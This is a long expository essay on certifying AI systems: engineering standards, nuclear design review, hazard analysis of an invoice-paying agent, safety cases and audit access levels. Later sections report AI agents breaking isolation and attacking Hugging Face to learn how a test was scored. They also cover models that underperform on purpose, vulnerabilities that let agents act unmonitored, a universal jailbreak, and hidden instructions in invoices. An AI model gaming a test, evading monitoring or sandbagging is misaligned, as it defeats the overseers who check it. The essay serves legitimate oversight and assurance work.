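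Engineers have certified critical software for decades, and an AI certifier might try to borrow their standards. DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, trace the code back to a requirement, and show that their tests exercised the code. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, sets four levels of risk reduction and calls for more rigorous development at the higher levels.

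These methods depend on a written specification of what the software should do, which a trained model doesn't have. Engineers train a model to spot false invoices because they cannot write rules that would catch them all. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about official approval of AI in machinery, calls the missing specification the "semantic gap". It adds that engineers cannot separate the part of a model that produces one behavior from the rest. With ordinary code, an examiner can ask for the lines that block payments above $10,000, but no developer can point to the weights that recognize a forged letterhead and show that those weights do nothing else.

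Code coverage also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. The code repeats a few operations, mostly multiplication and addition, with millions or billions of weights. Reading one invoice may run nearly all of it, so a developer could report almost complete coverage after a single test. A badly trained model running on the same code would get the same figure.

The older standards still suit the ordinary code around a model, such as the code that enforces the $10,000 limit. This is a strong reason to put the most important safeguards in that code where the design allows it.

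### What engineers are writing instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a replacement for some of this tracing, called "learning assurance". Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The developer first defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the weather, altitudes and runway types. It must then show that the data represent those conditions, control and record the training, and test the trained model on data set aside for testing. Because engineers often compress or convert a model before installing it, the developer must also verify the version that will run on the aircraft. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications along these lines.

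Industry standards bodies have also worked on this problem. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards used in aviation, set out to produce a joint process standard for AI in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in safety functions more generally and is meant to follow ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that surveys methods without setting requirements. ARP6983/ED-324 and TS 22440 were still drafts in early 2025.

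Documents for road vehicles have already been published. UL 4600, first issued in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars and is a different document from UL 3115. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Locherer and colleagues explain that both call for a safety case, as TR 5469 does. In a safety case, the developer breaks the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one.

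The developer then has to keep checking those claims after release. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects people near a machine. An engineer might set an alarm to go off when the system misses a person in five consecutive camera frames. The alarm shows that a particular claim in the safety case no longer holds, even though the average detection rate could still look fine. The developer must then find the cause and perhaps change the system.

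Turning a general safety requirement into something measurable is the hard part, as the paper acknowledges. It also finds that certifiers designated under EU law still have no commonly accepted, concrete and systematic methods for assessing AI, though they have such methods for ordinary software. The new standards specify what sort of evidence a developer should collect, but not how good it has to be.

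Standards for the EU AI Act are arriving slowly. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 on 23 July 2026. It is a standard for the developer's quality management system, so it mostly concerns process. BSI states that following it gives a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Under EU law, that presumption applies only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, and only to the duties the standard covers. The EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including biometric ones, to December 2027, which gives developers some time.

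Other bodies are writing rules for the certification schemes themselves. A draft international standard, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), gives guidance on developing such schemes for AI systems and is open for public comment until 3 November 2026. In July, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) published a draft framework for auditing AI, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports. Schemes launched before these documents are final may have to change their criteria or explain why they differ.

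### General-purpose models and the Appia plan

The engineering standards work best when a developer can describe the model's job and surroundings. A runway detector has a limited set of conditions to cover, so its developer can list them and check the training data against the list. A general-purpose model may write a poem, repair software and read an invoice, so its developer has no comparable list.

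None of the services in the table sets requirements for the architecture of a general-purpose model. BSI's risk-management scheme can be applied to a model, but it assesses how the developer handles the model's risks. HITRUST has some requirements for whoever trained the model, such as cleaning the training data, but it certifies only deployed systems and excludes software that is "built but not installed". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for evaluating the controls of companies that train foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. It does not set requirements for how the models should work.

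AIUC rightly argues that assessing the foundation model alone cannot establish whether a deployment has adequate controls. But the invoice company cannot examine how the laboratory trained the models behind its product, so it needs some evidence from the laboratory, as does every other company that builds on the same model.

The Appia Foundation wants to make such evidence reusable. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced Appia in June, with members including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Mastercard. Appia plans to publish free specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other with ways to assess whether a system meets them. The specifications will be modular, so each company has to demonstrate only what concerns its own part of a system. If a laboratory shows that its model meets a module's requirements, companies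 further down the supply chain can rely on that evidence without repeating the work. HITRUST already does something similar. If an AI provider takes part in HITRUST's program, a certified product can reuse the provider's results in full for 4 of the 44 requirements and in part for another 21.

Reusing evidence would avoid a lot of duplicate testing and give small companies evidence they could never collect themselves. The invoice agent and its checker would still need to be tested together, and a laboratory supplying evidence would have to specify the exact model version and settings it tested.

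The Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain* describes the specifications as still being drafted and leaves open whether the foundation will run its own certification schemes. Conformity will be a technical result with no legal force unless a law gives it some. The foundation's members write the specifications, and several of them sell models that others would assess. Their engineers know better than most outsiders what examiners can measure, but they also have an interest in setting requirements that their employers already meet. The foundation plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

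## Reviewing a design on paper

Once the requirements are fixed, examiners usually begin with documents, because a design flaw is cheapest to correct before anything is built. Nuclear regulators have taken paper review furthest. They approve whole reactor designs before a buyer has chosen a site, and their procedures show which questions can be settled on paper and which have to wait for the finished plant.

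### Approving a reactor that nobody has built

A company can ask the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a standard reactor design under Part 52 of the federal nuclear regulations. *Standard Design Certifications*, in the government's online text of the rules (eCFR), requires the design to be "essentially complete" except for site-specific elements, such as the structure that draws in cooling water. The applicant does not have to be planning to build anything.

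The main document is a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's systems, sets limits on its operation and analyzes possible accidents. In one required analysis, the applicant assumes that radioactive material escapes from the core into the containment building while the reactor runs at its highest intended power. It then calculates the dose a person would receive at the edge of the exclusion area around the plant. This dose must not exceed 25 rem in any two-hour period. The applicant also submits a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to cause an accident.

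A design without a site still depends on assumptions about its surroundings, such as the weather, and about equipment the certificate doesn't cover. Part 52 requires the applicant to specify "interface requirements" for that equipment and show that inspection, testing or analysis can later verify them. The Common Criteria evaluation of Windows 2000 was more lenient, because Microsoft could assume a benign environment and leave its customers to create it.

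The NRC's staff review the application, and a separate expert committee reports on its safety. The NRC issues the certificate as a federal regulation, so the public can comment on a draft. When a power company later applies to build the design, the NRC treats the questions it resolved during certification as closed. It can change the certified design only for listed reasons, such as protecting public health or correcting a material error. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) extended the life of a certificate from 15 years to 40. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC More than Doubles Duration of Reactor Design Certifications* (2025), a certificate alone does not authorize anyone to build or operate a plant, which requires a license.

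Britain has a voluntary equivalent, the Generic Design Assessment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, while environmental regulators examine the effects on the environment. ONR's guidance for applicants, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), divides the work into three steps. In the first, which takes about 12 months, ONR and the applicant agree on the scope and identify where the design falls short of British expectations. In the second, which also takes about 12 months, ONR looks for fundamental problems that could rule the design out. The third is a detailed assessment that takes about 24 months, in which ONR examines only a sample of the evidence. If satisfied, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, but the builder still needs a license for its site.

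ONR turns down some requests for reasons that also apply to AI. It will not issue a confirmation for one reactor module if the applicant leaves out interactions with neighboring modules that could affect safety. If an applicant submits only a control system, ONR considers that too little context for a balanced assessment. A request to certify a monitoring model without the agent it monitors would lack context in much the same way.

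These reviews are slow. NuScale applied for certification of its small reactor on 31 December 2016, and the NRC published *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) just over six years later. Westinghouse's AP1000 and three other designs entered the first British round in 2007. Its review finished in 2017, after a pause of several years, and two of the other designs dropped out. In the United States, the NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* lists applications from AREVA and Mitsubishi as suspended. The AP1000 also has a US certificate, which now runs to 2046, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*.

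Regulators can save time by sharing work. In September 2026 the British government told its regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). The reactor's developer, X-energy (2026), expects the assessment to take about three years and hopes to reuse documents that the NRC has already reviewed.

Applicants pay for the reviews in both countries, but they also have to pay to develop a design detailed enough to review. NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition* reported that Rolls-Royce SMR, a developer that had completed the second British step, had received £210 million from the government and £280 million in private capital. That money pays for developing the design, so it is a poor guide to the regulators' fees.

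An AI certifier could not take six years, because the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. The certifier would need a much smaller scope and a way to keep its findings about the stable parts of a system when the developer changes other parts.

### Checking that the product matches the design

A builder can install the wrong pump even when the certified design is excellent. Part 52 therefore requires every application to include inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry lists something the design specifies, a way to check it in the finished plant, and the result that counts as a pass. If the design specifies a minimum flow of water from an emergency pump, for example, engineers would run the installed pump, measure the flow and compare it with that minimum.

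Before certifying the design, the NRC must find that the whole list is necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that a plant conforms. The operator cannot start the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria. Setting the criteria this early also reduces the pressure to weaken them, because nobody yet has an expensive, half-finished plant that might fail.

European machinery law has a weaker version of this link, which relies largely on the manufacturer's own word. Locherer and colleagues explain that under rules that apply from January 2027, a notified body can examine a sample of an AI safety component and its documentation. The manufacturer then attests that its production process keeps later units consistent with that sample.

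An AI certifier could write its own list. For the invoice agent, with its checker model, its human approval above $2,000 and its $10,000 limit, some entries might look like this:

| What the design promises | Check at the customer's site | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service blocks any payment above $10,000 | Submit test payments of $10,000 and $10,001 | The service accepts only the first |
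| The agent cannot change supplier records | Attempt a change with the agent's own login | The database refuses |
| The checker reads the original invoice | Compare the file in the inbox with the file the checker received | The files are identical |
| A person approves payments above $2,000 with the invoice on the screen | Submit a test invoice for $2,001 | The payment waits, and the screen shows the invoice |
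| Both models are the certified versions | Compare version labels with the certificate | The labels match |

This is in some ways easier than checking a reactor, because a program can run most of these checks in minutes at every customer's site and repeat them after each update. It could, for example, catch a customer who raised the approval threshold and forgot to lower it.

The last row gives less assurance than the others. A reactor's designers can calculate from the drawings how a pump should behave, so showing that the plant matches the drawings also supports the safety analysis. A model's design documents may describe its data and training method in full, but nobody can work out from them how the model will handle the next invoice. A matching label shows at most that the invoice company has the model the certifier tested, and even that depends on the laboratory's honesty, because the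 company cannot inspect the weights.

### Following the data through the system

A design review of the invoice agent would start with a diagram of its components and the data passed between them. The agent reads each invoice that arrives in the inbox, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's record, and proposes a payment. The checker compares the proposal with the purchase order and the original invoice. A person approves the larger payments, and the payment service sends the money.

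Reviewers would mark every path that carries text written by outsiders, since that text can contain hidden instructions. In this design, both models read the original invoice, so an instruction hidden in it reaches both. Giving the checker only the agent's summary would not solve this, because the summary would pass on any mistake the agent made.

Reviewers would also ask which component decides whether a payment exceeds $2,000. If the agent decides, anyone who deceives the agent can avoid human approval. The payment service should make that comparison in ordinary code.

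Even then, the diagram would show a gap, because both limits apply to each payment separately. A deceived agent could pay a false invoice for $9,000 in five installments of $1,800, and no person would see any of them. Reviewers can find this flaw without running the system, while a tester who submitted thousands of ordinary invoices might never find it.

### Looking for hazards

Many methods of hazard analysis ask what happens if a component breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, also looks for accidents in which every component does what its designers specified. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as money sent to a thief. They draw a diagram of which components control which others, then take each control action and ask how it could cause a loss. STPA has four standard questions for this. For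 the action "submit payment", the answers might be:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not submit a payment when it should | A supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
| The agent submits a payment when it should not | The agent pays a false invoice, or pays a real one twice |
| The payment comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The money leaves before the checker has answered |
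| The action stops too soon or continues too long | A batch stops halfway, and the restart pays the first half again |

The analysts then work out how each of these could happen. For example, a payment could leave before the checker has answered if the engineers programmed the payment service to wait only 30 seconds before going ahead, so that a slow checker would not hold up business. If invoices then pile up at the end of the month and the checker takes 40 seconds to respond, the company sends out hundreds of unchecked payments, even though the checker's verdicts are correct and the payment service follows its specification.

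The analysts derive a requirement from this scenario. The payment service may release a payment only if it has the checker's approval for that exact invoice, amount and account, and it must treat no reply as a refusal. The certifier can check this in the code.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute many of the worst recent system failures to unexpected interactions like this one. They suspect that analysts often draw the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the people and organizations around the machine. Other researchers applied STPA to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found social hazards that nobody had recognized.

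In older methods, analysts use a list of prompts to ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts for AI, such as "is a lie" and "is biased". Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, also think analysts may need new prompts, but leave others to write them. "Is a lie" is a useful prompt for the invoice agent. If the agent gives the approver a false reason for a payment, the only protection is the original invoice on the screen, which helps only if the approver reads it.

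No method guarantees a complete list of hazards. The result depends on the analysts' skill and their knowledge of the business, so a certifier should have people who understand invoice fraud repeat part of the analysis.

### Safeguards that fail together

Reviewers also look for single points of failure, which are components whose failure alone is enough to cause a loss. The invoice agent, the checker and the approver all rely on the same supplier record, so they provide less protection than they appear to. If that record contains a thief's account number, all three will approve the payment. The agreed scope includes the assumption that the records are correct at installation, so reviewers need to ask who can change them afterward.

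The two models can also share a weakness. If each misses 1 percent of bad payments, the pair misses 1 in 10,000 when the misses are independent, but more when both models tend to miss the same payments.

If 10 percent of each model's misses have a cause that affects both models, such as a style of forgery that neither can recognize, then both models miss 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of bad payments for that reason. The other misses, 0.009 for each model, are independent and coincide in 0.009² = 0.000081 of cases. Together, the two models let through 0.001081 of bad payments, or about 1 in 925, which is nearly 11 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

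Adding another similar model would hardly help. If the same causes also defeat a third model with the same error rate, all three miss 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 999. Reducing the overlap between the original two from 10 percent to 1 percent would help far more, bringing the figure to about 1 in 5,050 without making either model more accurate. Reactor engineers use the same kind of formula for pumps and valves, because two pumps of the same make can fail for the same reason.

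Two models from different laboratories can still have a lot in common. Both have probably learned from much of the same public text, and one may have learned from the other's output. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Grok, a model from xAI, once refused a request on the grounds that it went against OpenAI's policy, presumably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. Some inputs are also hard for any system. A careful forgery may contain no visible sign that it is false, and then better training will not help either model.

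Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with a single component. They object to multiplying the failure rates, because there is no feasible way to show that complex components fail independently. Engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can look for signs of dependence. The 10 percent in the calculation is an assumption, and reviewers could not find the true figure in the design documents. Reviewers should reject any safety case that relies on the 1 in 10,000 figure unless the company has tested the two models together.

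### Resting the case on simple checks

If a second model adds so little certainty, the design may need a different kind of safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance should rest on parts of the system that engineers understand almost completely, and as little as possible on the trained model.

Their argument starts from the limits of testing. A commercial aircraft may have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years to support the aircraft figure. Engineers can certify conventional aircraft because they also examine the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults. They cannot examine a trained model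 that way, so they lack the well-founded prior confidence they would need to certify it after a feasible amount of testing.

Their solution is to treat the model as an unreliable component and surround it with guards. A guard checks what the model is about to do and intervenes if the action is unsafe. The guard should be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. For example, a drone controlled by AI can have a separate navigation system that takes over if the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, keeping it inside even if the AI flies badly.

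Nuclear plants already use layers of this kind. One system runs the plant efficiently, a second brings it back if it approaches its limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, and the other two reduce how often it has to act. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which the simple monitor must meet the strictest requirements and the AI function can meet lower ones. They note that this works best when losing the function is less dangerous than letting it malfunction. That is true of the invoice agent, since a late payment usually does less harm than a payment to a thief.

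The agent's $10,000 limit is a good guard in this sense, but it would not stop payment of a false invoice for $1,500. To do that, a guard would have to recognize that the invoice is false, which is the task the company needed a model for. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the central difficulty. A guard needs accurate information about the situation, and if that information comes from AI, the guard will act on the AI's mistakes.

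Sometimes the company can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle that runs on its own track, so it does not need to recognize pedestrians and other traffic. Similarly, the invoice company could use ordinary code that releases a payment only if an employee has placed a matching order, someone has recorded the delivery, and the account number matches the supplier's record. The guard would no longer have to judge whether the invoice looked genuine, but a person would have to handle bills without a purchase order, such as the electricity bill.

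The strongest objection concerns general-purpose agents, which do not have one task that the company could change. Suppose an office agent writes e-mails, edits files and runs programs. A rule that it may write only to colleagues is easy to enforce but would make the agent useless for dealing with customers. If it may write to customers, no simple rule can distinguish a helpful answer from one that gives away a trade secret. Bloomfield and Rushby largely concede this, writing that a guard for a general-purpose model may be unable to determine whether a request to rewrite a text comes from someone improving their English or from a plagiarist.

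This objection limits what guards can guarantee, but ordinary code can still restrict which files the office agent can open, how much it can spend and which programs it can run. A certifier could attest to those limits, but not that the agent will act sensibly within them. For an agent with a narrow task, the limits can cover most of what the buyer fears.

Other parts of the paper are less convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe language models as "model-free", meaning that they have no explicit picture of the world, and doubt that serious failures will become much rarer as the models improve. But they also cite evidence that such pictures may form implicitly during training. The case for guards does not depend on whether their doubt is justified, because even if a new model fails much less often, the certifier cannot establish its failure rate by reading the design. Not every product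 needs the reliability of an aircraft, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that sound statistical testing may be enough where the stakes are modest, as they probably are for small invoices.

### Examining the safety case

The company assembles its evidence into a safety case, and reviewers try to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard, that no credible new information should be able to change the conclusion. They want reviewers to search deliberately for such information, and the company to record any remaining doubts and why it considers them negligible.

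Companies often cite evidence that supports a smaller claim than the one they make. The invoice company might claim that hidden instructions cannot cause a payment, but cite a report showing only that 200 attempts by outside testers failed. A reviewer would ask whether the testers tried hiding instructions in images as well as text, and whether they had seen the checker's own instructions, which a former employee might know. If ordinary code blocks every payment without a matching order, the company can make a stronger claim about invoices for things nobody ordered, and the reviewer can verify it by reading the code.

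Locherer and colleagues, who look at the safety case from the notified body's side, want claims precise enough to measure and a structure that lets the assessor judge the risk without retesting the complete system. For example, "The checker misses no more than 1 percent of false invoices of these six types" could qualify if the company also explains why it chose those six, but "The checker is reliable" would be too vague.

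They also want the assessor to be able to examine each claim, argument and piece of evidence in isolation. This makes a long safety case manageable, but it could hide the weakness that the two models share. The claims that the agent and the checker each miss 1 percent may both be true, but multiplying the two rates is still an error. Reviewers therefore have to examine how the case combines its claims at least as carefully as they examine the claims themselves.

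Engineers disagree about how conclusive a safety case for AI can be. Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument whose conclusion follows if its supporting claims are true. They report an objection from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. He thinks such an argument is impossible for systems that operate in an open world, because nobody can list everything they will encounter. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the company can at least state what it does not know and either monitor it or accept the risk openly. Their approach is more useful for a certificate, because a buyer can read the stated doubts and decide whether they matter.

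### Findings and resubmission

A review usually produces a list of problems, and the applicant then revises the design. The developers of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese-French reactor, went through this several times. UK HPR1000's *The GDA process* shows that they submitted a preliminary safety report and then three successive versions of a fuller one. The last of the review's four steps took two years and ended in February 2022, according to UK HPR1000's *Step 4*.

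The certifier should refuse to certify the invoice agent until the company has corrected two flaws. The payment service must stop treating silence as approval, and the limits must count several payments to one supplier together. The design may be acceptable despite the models' shared weakness, but the company has not yet shown that it is. It could test the models together, or add the code that matches payments to orders and rely less on the models. The certifier also needs to know who can change supplier records.

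The certifier should describe each problem and leave the solution to the company. ONR prefers mature designs partly to avoid becoming part of the applicant's design process.

Reviewers then have to repeat the hazard analysis for everything the company changed, because a correction can create a new hazard. If the payment service now treats a missing response from the checker as a refusal, all payments will stop when the checker breaks down. Finance staff under pressure from unpaid suppliers may start making transfers by hand through the bank's website, where none of the certified safeguards apply. The revised design should therefore include a manual procedure for these outages, perhaps with two people approving each transfer, and the certifier should examine that procedure too.

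## What reviewers need: access, staff and money

A certifier can ask the invoice company who can change supplier records, but it can check the answer only if the company gives it access. The company can show reviewers its own code, settings and logs, but the weights and training records of its two models are trade secrets of the laboratories that made them. Reviewers would therefore have to inspect the software closely and test the models from the outside.

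With "black-box" access, auditors send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the weights and the calculations inside the model. "Gray-box" access falls in between and might include samples of training logs but not the weights.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine these kinds of access with other conditions. Like the Common Criteria levels, the AALs rate how rigorous the examination is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

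| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | The auditors' own tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
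| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training logs and data; the safety case; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; looking for models that underperform on purpose | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
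| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Verification built into the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

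At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. Such an audit could support a certificate about test results, but would give little support to one about how the company trained the model, because the auditors would be relying mostly on the company's own account.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

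No auditor appears to have published an AAL-2 audit since then. The outside reviews that AI companies allowed in the first ten months of 2026 mostly lasted days or weeks, but AAL-2 requires months.

### Protecting secrets during a review

Anyone who can read a developer's training records could also leak them. Companies considering a merger have a similar problem, because each needs to see the other's confidential data while they are still competitors. They often give the data to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI audits, along with monitored laptops, work on the developer's premises and nondisclosure agreements.

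OpenAI tried several of these measures in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Two nonprofits each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents: METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Redwood Research, which studies how people could lose control of AI. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

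OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. A certifier would have to examine the corrected system itself before issuing a certificate.

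METR had worked under better terms in 2025, when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic marked each redaction in the public version of the report and gave METR both versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states what kinds of information Anthropic removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. A certifier could publish a similar statement with every certificate. Outsiders would then know where secret material was missing and whether it mattered, without seeing the material itself.

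Reviewers also need to keep their private tests secret, because a developer that learns the questions can train its model to pass. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor in which a test can run on a model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trial used only small systems that were not in production.

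### Checking that the examined model is the deployed one

A reviewer with access to the weights can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one number in it. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not which file the developer's servers are running when a customer sends a request.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want AAL-2 auditors to develop statistical signatures of models. The reviewer sends the same prompts many times to the examined model and to the public service, then compares how often each answer comes back. Suppose the examined model answers "yes" to a prompt 60 percent of the time and the deployed one 50 percent. With about 515 answers from each, the reviewer would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the models were the same. If the shares were 60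 and 59 percent, the reviewer would need about 51,000 answers from each.

Many different prompts make the signature stronger, but a developer could still have changed how the model behaves in rare situations that none of the prompts cover. The reviewer should also send the prompts from an ordinary customer account. Otherwise, the developer could recognize the reviewer and route the requests to the examined model.

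At AAL-4, auditors would use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software loaded on it. That would give direct evidence of what is running, though auditors would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chip.

Even if the released model is identical to the one reviewers tested, the software around it may differ. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and after six hours of expert work it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute had tested the right model, but OpenAI then changed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had hired had confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), however, the institute was unable to verify the final configuration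 before the release.

The certifier can compare the invoice agent's deployed code and settings directly with the ones it examined. It can also regularly send signature prompts to both laboratories' models, which would be cheap and catch a laboratory that replaced a model without changing its version label.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the redactions. The official review began on 20 August, and METR published it on 28 October. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

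METR received the complete report, a draft of a review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence for an earlier internal decision about the model's abilities. At first, only a small group within METR could see the material. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, since that would make the reasoning useless for spotting bad intentions.

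Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question exposed a mistake in Anthropic's account of its own training, but METR learned of the mistake only because Anthropic looked for it and reported it honestly.

METR tried to reduce this dependence by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a company's account. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

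METR does not say who paid for the review. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to examine the text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Most of the difference came from corrections and added explanations, so a developer benefits from a review even before it is published.

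METR began reviewing another of these reports, for Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. It asked more than two dozen questions and sent its final text to Anthropic on 4 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not use the veto, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. A certifier still should not accept a veto, because a developer could use it to hide a refusal to certify.

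METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found parts of the argument weak. For instance, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that reviewers don't have when they must decide before release.

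### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information about how the test would be scored. OpenAI then invited METR to examine how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

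METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The review did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repetition.

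OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents.

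On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some the reviewers already had. The larger set changed their understanding of the incident. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that was organizing much of the work.

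To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. A certifier could use the same method whenever a developer chooses the records it hands over.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed them because most transcripts were far too long for people to read. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR found errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose. A reviewer with its own computing budget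 could at least have had another company's model repeat some of the work.

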